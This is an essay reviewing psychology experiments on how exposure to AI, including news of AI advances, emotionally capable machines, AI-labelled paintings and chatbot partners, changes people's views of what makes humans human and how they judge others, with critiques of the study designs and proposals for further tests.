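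### News about AI and what makes people human

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often responded by talking about what AI still couldn't do. They wondered whether AI was changing people's idea of what it means to be human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this.

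Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They considered ten to be shared with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten to be distinctive to people, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. The 200 people surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

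About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin had also expected this group to rate the attributes shared with AI, such as logic, lower, but it didn't.

Santoro and Monin found the same pattern when they simply told people that AI was improving. Their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. Neither account gives the size of the effect.

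An article about trees is a weak comparison, because news of any impressive technology might make people think about what machines lack. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports a better-controlled experiment, in which 1,400 people were randomly given news of advances either in AI or in other sciences, matched by field. Learning about AI reduced religious conviction. Santoro and Monin had suggested that AI might lead people to seek more spiritual experiences, since being spiritual is on their list of distinctively human attributes. Religious conviction isn't quite the same as spirituality, but the result is a reminder that people can call a trait essential to humanity without having more of it themselves.

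The experiments also took place before ChatGPT became widely known. Chatbots can now tell jokes and maintain a personality, so people might divide the 20 attributes differently today. They would probably still count feelings as distinctive, because few people think ChatGPT has them.

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, showed people a language model's replies instead of news about AI. Before and after seeing the replies, participants rated their own ability to act and to feel, and how unique to humans they considered these abilities. Afterwards they rated their own abilities higher but considered them less uniquely human. This is compatible with Santoro and Monin's findings, because a trait can be essential to people without being unique to them, as breathing is. The before-and-after design provides weaker evidence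 than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, since people may change their answers because they are answering for a second time.

### Machines that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that machines with apparent social and emotional abilities can make people seem less human. They explain this as the effect of one example on someone's idea of a whole group. Thinking of a politician involved in a scandal, for instance, makes people trust politicians in general less. Similarly, someone who sees a humanlike mind in a machine may begin to group it with people. Because the machine still seems to have less of a mind than a person does, including it lowers their view of people in general.

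Kim and McGill ran five main studies with online participants. In each one, some participants saw an AI or robot that seemed more emotionally capable than the one other participants saw. In the table of main results, a positive d means that the more emotional machine led to worse views or treatment of people.

| Participants | More emotional machine | Less emotional machine | What participants rated | Averages | d |
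|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Support for treating workers badly, 1 to 7 | 3.04 and 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 451, in four groups | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | How far people lack human qualities, 1 to 7 | 3.32 and 2.99 | 0.32 |
| The same study | Dancing robot with superhuman vision | Parkour robot with superhuman vision | The same | 2.83 and 3.16 | −0.37 |
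| 651, in three groups | AI therapist | AI that summarises survey answers | The same | 3.12 and 2.86 | 0.21 |
| 280 | AI that understands emotions | AI that often misreads them | How human a random stranger is, 0 to 100 | 77.8 and 83.4 | 0.27 |
| 331 | Assistant that responds to customers' moods | Assistant that writes summaries | How human a customer-service worker is, 0 to 100 | 83.7 and 88.3 | 0.23 |

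The bad treatment in the first study was replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their every movement in a warehouse. The people who had watched the robot dance also mostly opposed these ideas, but less strongly than the other participants.

Two of the studies also measured real choices. In the study with 280 people, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose which gift card they wanted if they won a draw. About 65% of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of the others. In the last study, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for customer-service workers' mental health. About 37% donated after reading about the assistant that responded to moods, compared with 50% after reading about the other assistant.

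In the study with 280 people, the gap between the humanness ratings of AI and a stranger narrowed by 20 points on the 100-point scale. AI's rating rose by about 14 points, and the stranger's fell by about 6.

Kim and McGill preregistered all the studies, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. However, several of the key differences are only just statistically significant, and some of the printed statistics don't agree with one another. The studies also lack an important comparison group, people who saw no machine at all. The article about less capable AI told readers that it "can't really 'feel' emotions like people do". This could have raised their opinion of people, which could explain the difference even if the emotionally capable AI didn't lower it.

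The study with 651 people is the best evidence against that explanation. Its third group read about a highly intelligent AI that diagnoses illnesses but has no emotional ability. That group scored 2.92 for dehumanisation, hardly different from the 2.86 for the survey program. Only the AI therapist led to a clearly higher score, although neither of the other descriptions dwelt on what AI can't feel.

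Most definitions of human-level AI concern cognitive work. If Kim and McGill are right, news that AI can do such work, like an accountant's job, should not make people seem less human, but news that it can comfort the bereaved might. The result for superhuman vision also suggests that "human-level" and "superhuman" AI could have opposite effects. When the robot could see X-rays and heat, participants apparently stopped grouping it with people, and the dancing version made people seem more human. But the robot had superhuman senses, not superhuman intelligence, so this is only weak evidence of how people would react to superintelligence.

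### Paintings labelled as human or AI

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) also found that comparison with AI can make people look better. In the first experiment, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half by respected artists and half AI-generated in those artists' styles. The researchers labelled the pictures "human-made" or "AI-made" at random. Participants gave lower ratings to the pictures labelled as AI-made, although more than 70% said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

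Later experiments tested how comparison with AI affects people's ratings of human art. Participants rated two paintings one after the other. The researchers compared groups who saw the same second painting, labelled as human-made, after a first painting labelled as either AI-made or human-made. In an experiment with 789 people, including a third group who saw a different order of labels, the second painting scored 4.85 for creativity after an AI-labelled painting and 4.62 after a human-labelled one. In a representative sample of 709 Americans, the scores were 5.14 and 4.95, an effect size (d) of about 0.17. People did not put a significantly higher price on the second painting after an AI-labelled one in either experiment.

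The creativity score averaged ratings of how creative, novel, likable and suitable for a gallery the painting was, so part of the increase may only mean that people liked the painting more. The result may also have little to do with AI, since any label that lowers people's opinion of the first painting, such as "student's copy", might make the second look better by comparison. Participants could also admire one painting more without changing their opinion of human creativity in general, and still expect AI to make people less creative, as many of Pew's respondents did.

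Comparison had a much larger effect on credit for joint work. In the last experiment, 527 people saw a painting described as a collaboration between an artist and an AI. Those who had just seen an AI-labelled painting credited the artist with 54% of the work, compared with 37% among those who had just seen a human-labelled one (d = 0.71).

AI art changed rapidly over the course of these experiments. Horton and colleagues ran the first two in 2017 and 2018, and the last in 2023, as image generators were becoming well known.

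*Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked an artwork less if they thought AI had made it, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs's 2025 thesis based on eleven experiments, found that people preferred human art more strongly when they chose between human and AI art than when they rated art on a numerical scale. Asking whether AI has reached "human level" also involves a direct comparison, so it may exaggerate the differences people see.

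*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports that using AI in creative work reduced the authenticity, love and other psychological benefits that creators got from the work. Order mattered here too, and the loss of positive feelings was larger when people had considered purely human work first.

### Why the first two findings seem to conflict

Santoro and Monin found that news about AI makes people place more value on distinctively human traits, while Kim and McGill found that emotionally capable AI makes people seem to have fewer human qualities. The results differ partly because the first study measured how much people value human traits, while the second measured how much they think other people have them. After reading about an AI therapist, a person could decide that love is what makes us human and also think that a stranger on the street has slightly less of it.

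The experiments also differed in what the machines could do and what the researchers compared them with.

| | Santoro and Monin | Kim and McGill |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which traits are essential to being human? | How human are people, and how should others treat them? |
| Comparison | News about AI, or no news about AI | A more emotional machine, or a less emotional one |
| Where AI seemed to match people | Shared abilities such as logic and language | Social and emotional ability |
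| Result | Distinctive traits became more important | People seemed less human |

The difference in the machines probably matters at least as much as the difference in the questions. People can easily distinguish themselves from an AI that is good at logic but seems to feel nothing, and they emphasise the traits it seems to lack. This is harder when the AI seems to have feelings too. Kim and McGill's own results fit this account, because the effect disappeared for the diagnostic AI and reversed for the robot with superhuman vision. Horton and colleagues' result also fits, because people who see AI art as a different kind of thing can use it as a foil for human art.

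If this is right, the AI effect that Santoro and Monin found could weaken as chatbots become better at expressing emotion. To test this, researchers could show people logical AI, emotional AI or no AI, and ask both kinds of question. The study by Jacobs and colleagues suggests that the answers could move in different directions, since its participants thought more highly of their own minds but considered them less special.

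### Does behaviour towards AI carry over to people?

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that whether AI is conscious matters less than whether people think it is. On their account, people who perceive a chatbot as conscious deal with it using the same mental habits they use with people, and practising those habits on the chatbot changes how they treat people. A user who bullies such a chatbot might become ruder to colleagues, while one who is patient with it might become more patient with them. Guingrich and Graziano therefore think there may be a case for regulating how people treat AI, even if it feels nothing.

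Some of Guingrich and Graziano's evidence comes from a study of 18 families who used voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. One parent said his son shouted at him because Google responded to that tone. But small children also shout in homes without voice assistants, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the assistant contributed. Guingrich and Graziano describe the findings on this kind of carry-over from AI to people as limited and sometimes indirect.

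Researchers have since tested the beginning of the proposed chain. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a month of randomly assigned conversations with relationship-seeking AI raised participants' belief that AI is conscious by about 5 percentage points and their impression that it seems conscious by 11 points. A single exposure had no significant effect on the belief, and most participants still thought AI wasn't really conscious. The random assignment makes this better evidence than the surveys of heavy users.

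*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,261 people, on whether working with AI changes how people judge others afterwards. Participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photo with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. They then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant. People who knew they had worked with AI gave lower ratings (d = 0.21 to 0.24). They had also been more demanding towards their partner. The two groups' captions were equally funny, so caption quality can't explain the result.

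This is good evidence that working with AI can affect how people judge someone else soon afterwards. It doesn't show that perceived consciousness is the reason, because Tey and colleagues varied whether people thought their partner was a machine, not whether the machine seemed conscious. People who thought they had worked with a machine judged more harshly, but the other group may also have been generous because they had just enjoyed working with Alex. A third group who wrote captions alone would show whether working with AI made people harsher or working with a person made them kinder.

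The effects may not last, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they matter much outside the laboratory. Participants rated the other person's caption immediately after the conversation, and Tey and colleagues say that future work should find out how long the effect persists. Kim and McGill also claim only that brief exposure changes attitudes and behaviour "at least transiently". People who use chatbots every day also deal with family and colleagues every day, and that experience may easily outweigh a few minutes with a machine. But repetition could also make the effects larger, since the month-long experiment found a change in belief that a single exposure did not produce.

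A direct test of Guingrich and Graziano's claim would vary both how conscious a chatbot seems and how politely people have to treat it. If they are right, a user's rudeness or kindness to the chatbot should have a larger effect on how they treat other people when the chatbot seems conscious.

### The brain as a computer

Neuroscientists compare the brain to a computer to explain the brain, and technologists compare the computer to a brain to explain the computer. In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) argue that the public mixes up the two comparisons, and so credits machines with too much wisdom and human minds with too little complexity. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that writers on computer-assisted learning reduced education to something like training Pavlov's dog. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly warn that mistaking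 AI systems for human-like minds gives people an impoverished picture of their own thinking.

The essay contains no experiment of its own. Baria and Cross rely partly on research into other metaphors, such as a study in which people's attitudes to crime depended on whether they read about it as a "virus" or a "beast". This research makes it plausible that describing brains as computers also has an effect, but it doesn't show what the effect is.

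One objection is that the comparison is literal rather than metaphorical, a view stated in the title of *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022). Brains and laptops might both meet an abstract mathematical definition of a computer. Baria and Cross accept that this may be true but reply that most people don't have that definition in mind. They note that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, but nobody should advertise it as one if people would then use guns to punch holes in paper. This is a good reply about public communication, but it gives neuroscientists no reason to abandon the idea among themselves.

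A stronger objection is that people may resist the comparison. Santoro and Monin's participants put more emphasis on love, humour and morality, rather than reducing their idea of humanity to what computers can do, and still saw logic as part of being human. Kim and McGill's results are more favourable to Baria and Cross, since a more humanlike machine did make people seem less human. However, the diagnostic AI, which is closest to the usual idea of a thinking computer, had no such effect.

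There is better evidence that descriptions can make machines seem to have more of a mind. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* found that people attributed more mental abilities to language models after watching a video that presented them as companions. In an experiment with 2,370 people, *AI assessment changes human behavior* found that participants presented themselves as slightly more analytical when AI was assessing them than when a person was. The difference reversed when participants first wrote down a reason why an algorithm might pay attention to emotions and intuition. This suggests they were trying to impress the assessor by showing what they thought it valued, and they may not have come to see themselves as more like computers.

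None of these experiments varied the brain metaphor. Researchers could vary it by giving people two explanations of memory, only one of which uses computer terms, and then asking how complex human minds are.

### No test of AGI forecasts

None of the experiments described here randomly exposed people to forecasts of human-level AI, or to rival definitions of AGI, and then measured their views of human minds, so the results can't establish how the forecasts affect those views. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

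News of AI advances is the closest substitute for forecasts, because both are about machines catching up with people. But someone reading the news can still point to what AI can't do yet. A forecast that AI will do everything by 2040 makes that response temporary at best. Forecasts could therefore have a stronger effect than the news in Santoro and Monin's experiments, or a weaker one if readers don't believe them.

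The article about emotionally capable AI that Kim and McGill gave participants was more like a forecast, since it included experts' opinions about what AI might do in future. But both groups read about the future, and their articles differed only in the last paragraph, on AI's emotional abilities. The experiment therefore shows the effect of that paragraph, not the forecast.

*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used videos to change whether people believed that robots could ever have conscious minds. Those who came to believe it saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive, but not to human safety or jobs. They nevertheless expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots. Participants found the speaker less convincing in the video arguing that robots could have minds, so a better speaker might have produced larger effects. The experiment measured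 how distinctive people felt humans were, but not whether they thought less of human minds.

The videos about machines, tools and companions are the closest thing to rival definitions, but the study that used them measured beliefs about AI's mind, not about human minds. AI art is a poorer substitute for a forecast or a definition, because people learn from a label on a painting only who made it, not what machines in general will be able to do.

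An experiment could give people the same forecast date with different definitions of AGI. One group would read that by 2035 AI will do all office work, another that it will match people socially and emotionally, and a third that it will far surpass them at everything. A fourth would read a forecast about another science, such as medicine. Kim and McGill's account predicts that the second group, but not the first, will see people as less human. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). They would also have to question participants again weeks later, and preferably show them more than one forecast, since people hear about AGI repeatedly over years.
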